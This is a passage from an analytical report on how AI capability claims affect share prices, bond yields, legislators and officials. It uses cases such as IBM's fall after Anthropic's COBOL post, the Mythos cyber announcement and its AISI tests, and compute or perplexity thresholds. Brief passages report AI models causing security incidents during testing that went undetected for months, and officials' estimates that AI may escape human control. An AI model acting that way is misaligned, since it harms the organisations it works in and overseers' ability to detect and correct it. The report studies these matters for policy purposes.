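Suppose that α is zero and β is 0.8, and that a rival announces a new AI model on day 0.

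| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.4% | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| 0 | −1.0% | −0.8% | −5.0% | −4.2% |
| +1 | +0.5% | +0.4% | +1.4% | +1.0% |

The cumulative abnormal return over the three days is −3.4%. Whether that could be chance depends on how much the share's returns usually vary. If its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation of three-day totals is 1.5 × √3 ≈ 2.6 points, so a total of −3.4% could easily be due to chance. The abnormal return on day 0 alone is 2.8 standard deviations below zero, which would rarely happen by chance. Because the choice of days can change the conclusion, researchers should choose the days before they look at the returns.

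The abnormal return also reflects any other news about the company on those days. Averaging over many announcements reduces this problem because unrelated good and bad news tends to cancel out. If three-day abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 500 of them has a standard error of 2/√500 ≈ 0.09 points, so unrelated news can distort a single case much more than the average.

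### IBM and the COBOL post

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic published a blog post about modernising programs written in COBOL, a 1950s language that banks, insurers and governments still use on IBM mainframes. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their largest one-day drop since October 2000 (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*). If the market had fallen 2% and IBM normally moved in line with it, that would still leave an abnormal return of about −11%.

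The central claim in Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026) was only that its programming tool, Claude Code, could "automate the exploration and analysis phases that consume most of the effort". In those phases, engineers work out what the old code does and which parts depend on one another. The customer's own engineers would still plan the work and decide whether the tests were good enough.

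Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic went further, writing that AI "automates the code analysis and implementation", that the approach works for COBOL systems of any size, and that teams could modernise their code "in quarters instead of years". The post included no test results and described no finished project.

Some news coverage left out the limit on Anthropic's claim. The Reuters headline attributed to Anthropic the claim that AI "can modernize COBOL", though the story quoted the sentence about exploration and analysis. Oreskovic (2026), in *IBM gets a taste of the Anthropic treatment*, wrote that Claude was "coming to the rescue" and quoted only the promise about quarters and years. The subheading of ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization* called the post "research", which gives marketing more authority than it deserves.

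Others were more careful. heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems* noted that people would still have to supervise the work, and Ashley (2026), in *IBM vs. Anthropic*, said the post was about discovery, analysis and documentation. Journalists widened the claim somewhat, mostly in headlines and short summaries, but a reader could have taken the broad version from the post itself. Neither the coverage nor the post shows which version the people who sold IBM shares had in mind.

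There is a good case that investors overreacted. heise online pointed out that IBM had introduced an AI assistant for translating COBOL into Java two and a half years earlier, and that its chief executive had described the tool as widely used in 2025. An analyst told Bloomberg that mainframe operators had long been able to modernise more efficiently but had not done so. IBM's newer programming tool, Project Bob, includes Claude among its models, as Ashley notes. IBM also argued that moving code does not reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software. Mainframe specialists made a similar point in IT Brew's *Can COBOL'ers collab with Claude Code?* (2026), although both they and IBM benefit if mainframes are hard to replace.

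The fall was arguably reasonable. Leaving a mainframe has been slow, risky and expensive, which helps IBM keep its prices high. A tool that makes leaving cheaper could reduce IBM's profits even if few customers left, because the rest could bargain harder. IBM's own tool posed less of a threat, since IBM could design and sell it to keep customers on its machines.

How large a fall would be reasonable depends on how much IBM stood to lose. Suppose a share is worth $100 if most mainframe customers stay and $60 if most leave, and investors think there is a 10% chance that they will leave. The share should then cost

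0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $60 = $96.

A 13.2% fall takes the share price to about $83.30, which implies that the chance of most customers leaving has risen to 42%. If the share would be worth only $20 after they left, the same percentage fall would imply a rise from 10% to only 25%. The price alone can't show which example is right, but the first is probably closer because IBM also has large consulting and cloud software businesses. In that case, investors raised the chance to 42% because of one post with no test results, which is a large change for so little evidence.

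Investors also had other news to consider besides the post. Software shares had been falling for months over fears about AI, and Thomas reported that CrowdStrike and Datadog also slumped that Monday as investors weighed a new Anthropic security tool. By the end of that day, IBM had lost more than 26% of its value in February, so it had already lost about 15% before the post appeared. Some sellers were probably revising their view of AI in general, and the post gave them a reason to sell IBM first.

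### IBM after the fall

IBM's shares had recovered to more than $306 by 7 July, above their price before the post. A week later they fell 25% in a day, to $217, which Fortune (2026) described as probably the largest drop in the company's modern history. This time the cause was IBM's own warning that second-quarter revenue had grown by only 1%.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that day in *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors* (2026) that clients had moved their spending to servers, storage and memory in late June, before expected price rises, and that large deals had slipped. Mainframe sales were down 42% from a year earlier, when IBM had just launched a new model. The chief financial officer saw "no evidence of clients moving off the mainframe", according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM cuts outlook as software and mainframe weakness weighs on results* (2026). Krishna added that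 clients with 85% of installed capacity were keeping or expanding it. He did not say why the others were not, or whether 15% was unusual.

IBM (2026) reported that total revenue rose 5% in the third quarter. Revenue from transaction processing, the software most closely tied to mainframes, rose 10% at constant exchange rates after falling 9% in the second quarter. Mainframe sales were still down 20%, and consulting revenue was flat. Wheatley (2026) reported in *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back* that the shares gained more than 4% on the day of the results but lost the entire gain in late trading.

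By October, there was no clear sign that AI tools were driving customers away from mainframes. This is only weak evidence that investors overreacted in February, because even Anthropic's timetable was several quarters. A bank that decided in March to rewrite its systems could easily still be running them on a mainframe in October.

AI also hurt IBM in another way. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted by Sataua (2026) in *'We did not adapt and move quickly enough'*, said the delayed mainframe purchases showed "the AI pull" on companies' budgets. An investor who sold in February expecting AI to damage the mainframe business would have been right about the second quarter, but the damage had nothing to do with rewriting COBOL. The recovery in between does not prove the sellers wrong either, because the July price reflected more than four months of other news.

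### Studies of many announcements

Larger studies find much smaller reactions. Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, examined 526 AI-related announcements by companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index between 2015 and 2024. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%, a loss of about €88 million for a company worth €50 billion. The reaction was less negative when a company named specific AI technologies, worked with AI specialists or made its announcement after ChatGPT's release. References to regulation such as the EU's AI Act made no significant difference.

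The result on specific technologies fits the idea that investors discount vague claims because any company could make them. But companies that can name a technology may also have better projects, and investors may have been responding to the projects rather than the wording. The negative average could mean that investors doubted the claims, or that they believed them but thought the investment too expensive.

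In the UK, Kurter and Bhatti's *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* found an average effect of +0.114% on the day of the announcement, which was not statistically significant. The study covered only 138 announcements from 53 FTSE 100 companies, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the European one. Neither study supports the idea that investors routinely reward large European companies for mentioning AI.

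Announcements by AI developers can also move the shares of other companies. *OpenAI's technological announcements* (Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared Taiwanese "AI concept stocks", shares in companies that investors associate with AI, with shares in similar companies outside the group. The AI stocks had higher abnormal returns around OpenAI's announcements, and the gap widened over longer periods. Returns depended on how original OpenAI's product was and how widely brokers and financial websites recognised a company as an AI stock. Companies' spending on research and development had little long-term effect.

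Recognition may have mattered because investors bought whatever carried the label, or because brokers had correctly identified which companies would benefit. The second explanation is plausible in a country whose factories make much of the world's AI hardware. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to compare companies with equal AI sales but different labels.

Investors can also react too little. The release of ChatGPT did more than any other to change public expectations of AI. Yet in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, Terada found that it had no statistically significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, the companies with the most at stake. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT modestly, as a research preview, and nobody could have known how people would use it. Gains at one company and losses at another could also have hidden an effect.

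### Bond yields around model releases

A share price depends both on the profits investors expect and on how much they value money in the future. To isolate the second factor, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bonds, whose payments do not depend on AI companies' profits. The July 2026 version examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models.

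On average, long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a 20-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, a fall in yield from 4.5% to 4.4% raises the price by about 1.9%.

Because many other things affected bond yields in those years, the researchers repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each calendar year. In a second test, they kept the real dates but shifted the yield series backwards and forwards in time. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds examined.

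| Trading days before and after release | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |

This is moderately good evidence of a reaction within about three weeks of a release, but weak evidence of one over the longer period. The second test used fewer releases, so it was less likely to detect a real effect.

Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases when the median forecast date for general AI moved closer, and was smaller and not significant around the other 13. If publicity alone moved bonds, yields would more likely have reacted similarly to both groups, so investors seem to have responded at least partly to how good the models were. Yields also began to fall before the release dates, possibly because some outsiders had early access. The wording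 of the announcements cannot have caused that early fall unless it had leaked.

The direction of the change is harder to explain. Leaving out uncertainty, a standard approximation for the real interest rate is

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the annual probability of an outcome that would make savings worthless, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save, so both expectations should raise interest rates. Yet yields fell around releases that were good news about AI progress.

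With γ set at 2, the average change corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth or a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. Taken literally, this means investors responded to better AI by expecting slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome.

The fall in yields also has more optimistic explanations. If the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people who save a large share of their income, they will buy more bonds and push yields down. Howard Kung and colleagues propose that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and makes its debt safer. In the newsletter post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, thetwocents and Kung also question whether the fall in yields must mean that investors expect less growth. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up by Björkegren,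 found that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that their data cannot show what investors expect it to do.

### AI washing

AI washing is the practice of making false or inflated claims about a company's use of AI. The name comes from greenwashing, the equivalent for environmental claims. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) points out that both kinds of claim are hard for outsiders to check.

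In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia had told the public that its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", but the SEC found that the company did not have the AI capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two companies paid $400,000 in total, without admitting or denying the findings.

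Two cases from 2025 concerned human work presented as automated. The SEC found that Presto Automation had misleadingly claimed that its drive-through voice system eliminated the need for restaurant staff to take orders, when most orders needed human help. The SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, over claims that its AI completed purchases without human intervention. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million while contract workers processed the orders by hand.

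All four cases depended on facts that an investigator could check, such as whether a system existed or who did the work. A claim that a model "understands" finance would be much harder to prosecute, and US courts often dismiss vague praise as puffery that no reasonable investor would rely on. Enforcement therefore probably deters false specific claims more than grand vague ones. Companies also have some choice about where to make their boldest claims. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes firms that use cautious language in annual reports and make larger claims in videos, presentations and social media.

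Investors gradually see through some of the exaggeration in AI announcements. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied Chinese listed companies outside the financial sector from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored each company's AI rhetoric by multiplying the frequency of AI terms in its reports by an AI model's rating of how exaggerated its presentation slides were. They scored real investment separately, combining patents, spending on AI assets and the pay of technical staff. A company's rhetoric did not significantly predict its later investment.

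Companies with high rhetoric scores had positive abnormal returns for three to six months after disclosure and negative ones over six to twelve months. Social security funds and larger mutual funds reduced their holdings in companies whose rhetoric exceeded their investment, partly because of what they learned on site visits, while funds with shorter horizons tended to buy. According to Wen and Guo's summary of a 2025 study by Li, talk about AI in the United States raised returns around earnings announcements, but only real investment was associated with gains over the next 180 trading days.

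The pattern is what one would expect if companies had misled some investors for several months. But the rhetoric score measures style more than truth, so a company with excellent AI could score highly because its slides use enthusiastic language. Calling every high score "washing" would lead people to dismiss some accurate claims.

Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by about 600% after what the law firm Robbins LLP calls a vague pivot to AI. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot*, treats the case as an example of AI washing, but a company can announce a plan without saying anything false.

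### What prices cannot separate

Investors who feared a panic could have sold IBM shares even if they thought Anthropic's post was trivial, just as people can buy shares for fear of missing out without believing a claim. Guesses about how other investors will react should matter less as time passes, so a price change that lasts for months is better evidence of belief than one that lasts for days. But new information also arrives over those months, as it did for IBM.

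Price movements also don't show whether investors are reacting to the wording of an announcement or to the news in it. Comparing the reactions to Anthropic's post and IBM's earlier COBOL assistant doesn't solve this problem. The tools did similar work, but a rival's tool threatens IBM's profits in a way that its own does not, so the reactions should differ even if the wording were identical. Ordinary event studies have the same problem because companies choose their wording to suit their news.

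An experiment could separate all three. Researchers would give professional investors the same facts about a model but randomly vary whether the announcement says it "understands" the subject. They would then ask the investors what the company's shares are worth and what other investors will pay for them tomorrow. If the wording changed only the second answer, the investors would be reacting to it because they expect others to believe the claim.

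## What moves legislators and officials

Few of the legislators and officials who write rules for AI models will test those models themselves. Unlike investors, they don't lose money when they misjudge a model, and nothing records their beliefs as precisely as share prices record investors' beliefs. There is also less evidence about them, and much of it concerns what they pay attention to or whom they listen to.

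### An experiment with state legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the largest experiment on legislators and AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff and an AI think tank emailed every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people. Each office received one of six emails at random. The email contained a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and it emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar.

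The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. According to the full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, engagement was 28% higher with expert information than with background alone, and 34% higher with a story. These are relative increases, so if 10% of the offices that received only background had engaged, the figures would be 12.8% with expert information and 13.4% with a story. With about 2,400 offices in each group, a gap of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance, so the researchers are right to treat stories and expertise as equally effective. Emphasizing ethics also worked as well as emphasizing competition.

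All of this evidence is about attention. The researchers did not measure what anyone thought AI could do, and an aide might click on a link because a claim is convincing, alarming or hard to believe. In their article, Schiff and Schiff call stories "at least as persuasive as expert information", but the paper makes the weaker claim that stories are as effective as expert information in "engaging" legislators.

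The experiment suggests that legislators' offices will engage with a vivid account even without expert backing. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, so a striking claim may get the most attention where people have the least to compare it with. But the stories the researchers describe were about events and rivalry between countries, so a claim that a model has mastered a field may have a different effect.

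### Whether officials change their minds

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, measured beliefs directly in a national survey of local and state policymakers. Lee presented them with established expert findings on three policy debates, some chosen to suit Republicans and others Democrats. The policymakers' beliefs and preferences moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side. The result held in comparisons between groups and in comparisons of the same people's answers. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found the study "nearly perfectly replicable" from its published data. This confirms the analysis but doesn't show that a new sample of officials would respond in the same way.

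Strong evidence can have a large effect on policymakers' views. In another study, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, it raised their support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale.

These results are good news if the evidence officials see is sound. An official who readily accepts expert findings will learn from an independent test of an AI model, but will also be misled by a company's claim that looks like an expert finding. The two can be hard to tell apart when a model is new, because the only experts who have used it may work for its developer. Lee's participants did not face this problem, since the findings they read were already well established.

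Researchers could study how claims about AI models affect legislators by adapting a field experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer. He told the Niskanen Center that he briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills, choosing four of 16 bills at random for each legislator. For bills on AI, researchers could vary whether the briefing described a model using its maker's announcement or an outside test, and then see which bills the legislators supported.

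### What national security officials say they believe

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, conducted between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. IST sent 350 invitations through professional contacts and their suggestions. Because 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, the survey shows what officials who follow AI closely believe. Their colleagues may expect much less or much more of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists agree that it can be built safely, supported the project.

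The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain by 2032. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

The think tank's summaries made some of these results sound firmer. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years", as quoted by Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. But the median estimate was 33%, so most respondents thought it more likely not to happen. According to the foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. That majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both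 questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

The evidence about whom officials rely on comes from written answers, in which many respondents said that the government lacks the expertise to judge AI for itself and depends on the companies that sell it. One described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that officials without their own benchmarks must take claims about capability on faith, but they don't report how many respondents raised the problem.

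Cybersecurity Dive reported this as a finding that the government "lacks the ability to verify" developers' claims. The survey shows only that some respondents think so. The US government has some capacity, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. That capacity may still be too small, and the respondents are well placed to have an opinion on that.

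They saw people around them both overestimate and underestimate AI. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote, while another complained that companies promise everything and their models "fail drastically" in national security work. Both could be right, because an official can expect too much of today's system and too little of next year's replacement.

The most specific answers about what AI can do came from 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity specialists, who completed an optional set of questions. Of these, 92% thought AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% thought the agents could match human experts on specific tasks. The survey opened about three weeks after Anthropic announced a model with these abilities. The announcement may have influenced the answers, but no earlier survey exists to show by how much.

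### Where Congress gets its advice

A larger survey by the consultancy Penta Group suggests officials increasingly consult AI itself. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% of 2,060 respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. About six in ten used it at least once a day, most often for background research. Daily use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%).

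It is unclear how many of the respondents make policy. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) describes them as federal policymakers, senior staff and "key opinion formers", and Axios' *AI+ Government* calls them "senior staffers". Congress has 535 voting members, so legislators can have been only a minority of the respondents. Staff views still matter because staff write much of what legislators read.

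Regular use of AI models could make officials' beliefs about them more or less accurate. Someone who works with a model every day sees its successes and mistakes and has less need to rely on announcements. But the tool in a congressional office may be well behind the best models. It may also leave out important qualifications when an aide asks it to summarise an announcement.

In 1972, Congress created its own expert body for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced about 750 reports over 23 years. A politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved its full studies. The office cost $22 million a year when Congress abolished it in the 1990s, during a push for smaller government led by Newt Gingrich. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how company briefings, lobbyists and outside groups now fill much of the space it left.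 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them, though not all of this lobbying concerned AI.

Some independent advice remains. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Fellowships place technologists in congressional offices, although critics object that some have links to the industry. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which runs one of these programmes, told Transformer that staff often come to him having been told only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

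A company's briefing can be accurate and still mislead by omission. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks Congress needs someone to "help legislators understand what they're not being told". For a claim like Evo 2's "deep understanding", an adviser who had read the preprint could tell a committee which viruses the model handled badly, or tell a sceptical committee what it does well. A revived Office of Technology Assessment would cost about $100 million a year by one estimate, and a careful study in this field can be out of date before it is published.

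### The Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

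The claim was broad, but much easier to check than a claim that a model understands a subject. Anthropic described three of the flaws, which developers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. For many flaws that were still unfixed, the company published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code computed from a text that doesn't reveal its content. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company already had them in April. A developer without real flaws to show would be taking a large risk by publishing hashes, so the claim was stronger evidence than an ordinary boast. However, a hash does not show how serious a flaw is, and calling a model too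 dangerous to release also advertises it.

Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* credits the announcement with reviving Congress's interest in AI, which had faded since a series of closed-door briefings for senators in the previous Congress. Disclosures such as Anthropic's worried many members at a House subcommittee roundtable on AI on 16 April. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the experts there whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

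*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article about the roundtable reposted by Rep. Min's office, describes Mythos as apparently able to "hack major institutions like banks, government agencies and major corporations". Anthropic had claimed that the model could find and exploit flaws in software that such institutions use. It had not claimed that Mythos could get past a bank's monitoring and security staff, which breaking into a bank also requires. None of the lawmakers quoted in the article repeated either claim, so the article shows that they were alarmed but not which claim they believed.

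Within weeks, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. The researchers also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimate would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

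These results support the claim that Mythos was a real advance, but they also show the limits of the news article's version of that claim. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The researchers wrote that they could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. They also did not test Anthropic's claim about thousands of unknown flaws, which depends on what developers find when they examine the reports.

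Mythos also failed a simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of the model passed that simulation in three of ten attempts and completed the company network attack in six. The network attack result had risen from three in ten, which could be luck, but the success on the industrial simulation is harder to attribute to luck because no model had solved it before. A legislator who had dismissed the April announcement as marketing would have been badly wrong, and one who had learned the caveats in April would have needed to update them by mid-May.

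Congress heard about the model largely from companies. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held a closed briefing for the House Homeland Security Committee, and the chairman of one of its subcommittees planned a hearing related to Mythos. Later in the year, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had caused security incidents during testing, a group of members wrote to complain that the company had not given them information they had requested. In the letter, which Rep. Casar's office published, they noted that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Legislators who rely on a developer for information can hardly learn of such failures until the developer detects them.

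The strongest government action came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had just released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public. A news article posted by Rep. Liccardo's office reports that Amazon had told the government of a possible way around those safeguards, and that Anthropic believed this had led to the controls. If so, officials were responding more to a specific technical warning than to the grand language of the April announcement, although that announcement may have made them quicker to act.

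Members of Congress were sceptical and cautious about the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, from Rep. Liccardo's office, reports that two Democrats and two Republicans asked the department for its legal authority and technical evaluations. Their request for the evidence behind a decision about a model's abilities would also make sense for any announcement.

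### Computing power as a legal threshold

Some laws regulate AI models by how much computing power went into training them, so that regulators don't have to judge what each model can do. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this category, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computing power for other reasons, such as a large number of business users.

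California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for reinforcement learning and other later training. Developers must publish information about these models on release, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A 2023 executive order by President Biden used the same threshold but set a lower one, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

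Two of the models that the Evo 2 preprint compares show how much depends on where the line is.

| Rule | Threshold | Evo 2 (2.3 × 10²⁴) | Llama 3.1 (3.6 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, biological models (revoked) | 10²³ | Above | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| California's act | 10²⁶ | Below | Below |

The Arc Institute announced Evo 2 a month after the executive order ended. Under the order, a company training such a model would have had to report it to the government, because its training used 23 times the computing threshold for biological models. This requirement would have applied regardless of whether Evo 2 was the largest AI model in biology or understood DNA.

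Thresholds based on computing power are attractive mainly because computing power can be measured. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it tends to rise with a model's abilities and risks, and that it can be counted early and verified by outsiders. A developer can estimate it before training by assuming about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. Training on this scale is also expensive, so the rules don't affect most small companies and universities.

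The example also shows a weakness, since nobody would expect those two models to differ much in how dangerous they are. Hooker objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that first needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, below both the Californian and European thresholds.

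Something like this may already have happened. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and if that figure covers all the training that California counts, they fall outside the act's definition of a frontier model. An official who used the threshold as a guide to ability would have misclassified some of the world's best models.

Training thresholds also leave out the computing power used to run a model. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos kept getting further in the simulated attacks as the researchers let it process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens. The same model can therefore be much more capable for a user with a larger budget. Thresholds also miss differences in safeguards, such as those between the closely related Fable and Mythos, because safeguards greatly affect the risk but barely change the training total.

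Most of these objections apply to computing power as a measure of danger, and have less force against its use as a first filter, which is how Heim and Koessler defend it. Flagging a harmless model creates some paperwork for its developer. Missing a dangerous one is worse, and here the European law has an advantage because officials can add a model that falls below the threshold. There is strong evidence that more computing power usually produces a more capable model, other things being equal, but no comparable evidence that serious danger begins at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Governments chose these round numbers when outside estimates put the largest models at a few times 10²⁵.

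### Perplexity as a limit on ability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits, an idea that came from Pachocki.

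One clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than computing power is that the limit would not go out of date each time pretraining became more efficient. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with half the operations, the computing total falls but the perplexity does not change.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

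Gaming a limit works in the opposite direction from gaming a benchmark, because the developer wants the model to look weak. A simple trick shows how easy this could be. Suppose a model gives each possible next token a probability p, and the developer averages this with a blind guess among all V tokens in its vocabulary:

q = p/2 + 1/(2V).

The tokens keep the same ranking by probability, so a model that always picks the most likely one will write exactly the same text as before. But the probability of the right token falls by almost half in most cases, which adds nearly one bit per token. A perplexity of 8 could rise to almost 16 without any loss of ability. An inspector who could examine the model would spot this particular trick, so a limit would need inspectors with access to the model and a test text they control. They could also measure bits per byte, which would remove differences caused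 by how developers split text into tokens.

Even with inspections, a company that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and spend its computing power on reinforcement learning, which is probably why o3 outperforms GPT-4o. Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models suggests that a limit might slow progress but not stop it, and the effect would probably shrink as companies adapted.

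It is also unclear how perplexity would measure how far a model exceeds people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that was far below people at most intellectual work. Outperforming people at this task was therefore a poor guide to general ability. The companies would have to set the limit as a perplexity value and use other tests to find out what models at that value can do.

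Evidence supports both yardsticks as descriptions of how training improves models, but it doesn't justify using either to set a safety limit. That would require knowing which abilities appear at a given number, and neither measure is enough to determine that. The idea that a single quantity tracks intelligence makes this gap in the evidence look smaller than it is, as the word "largest" does in an announcement. Kaplan's objections therefore deserve weight, although Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in which rule the industry adopts.

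Testing models directly for dangerous abilities comes closest to what officials want to know, but the tests become less useful as models improve. The AI Security Institute expects that simulated networks without defences will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it is building harder ones. A count of operations doesn't need to be rebuilt in this way, which helps explain why lawmakers still use it despite its faults.

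## Cases followed from the claim to its consequences

Experiments, surveys and share prices each show one step between a claim and a decision. A case history can cover all the steps, including what someone said, who believed it, what they did and what the system could do. It can show that a claim can affect decisions in this way, but not how often this happens. The cases below are well known because they ended in a lawsuit, a failed product or a public quarrel, and announcements that nobody acted on leave little to study. The first three involve companies that claimed too much for a system, while the last involves critics who gave readers reason to expect too little.

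### Stable Diffusion and the two-gigabyte file

Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, makes images from written descriptions. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, said the company had started with 100,000 gigabytes of pictures and compressed them until the file took up only two, and that the result could "recreate any of those". In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI and other companies for copyright infringement, and their lawyers later quoted the remark as evidence that the file contains the artists' work. Stability AI's lawyers played down the remark as an "isolated" choice of word.

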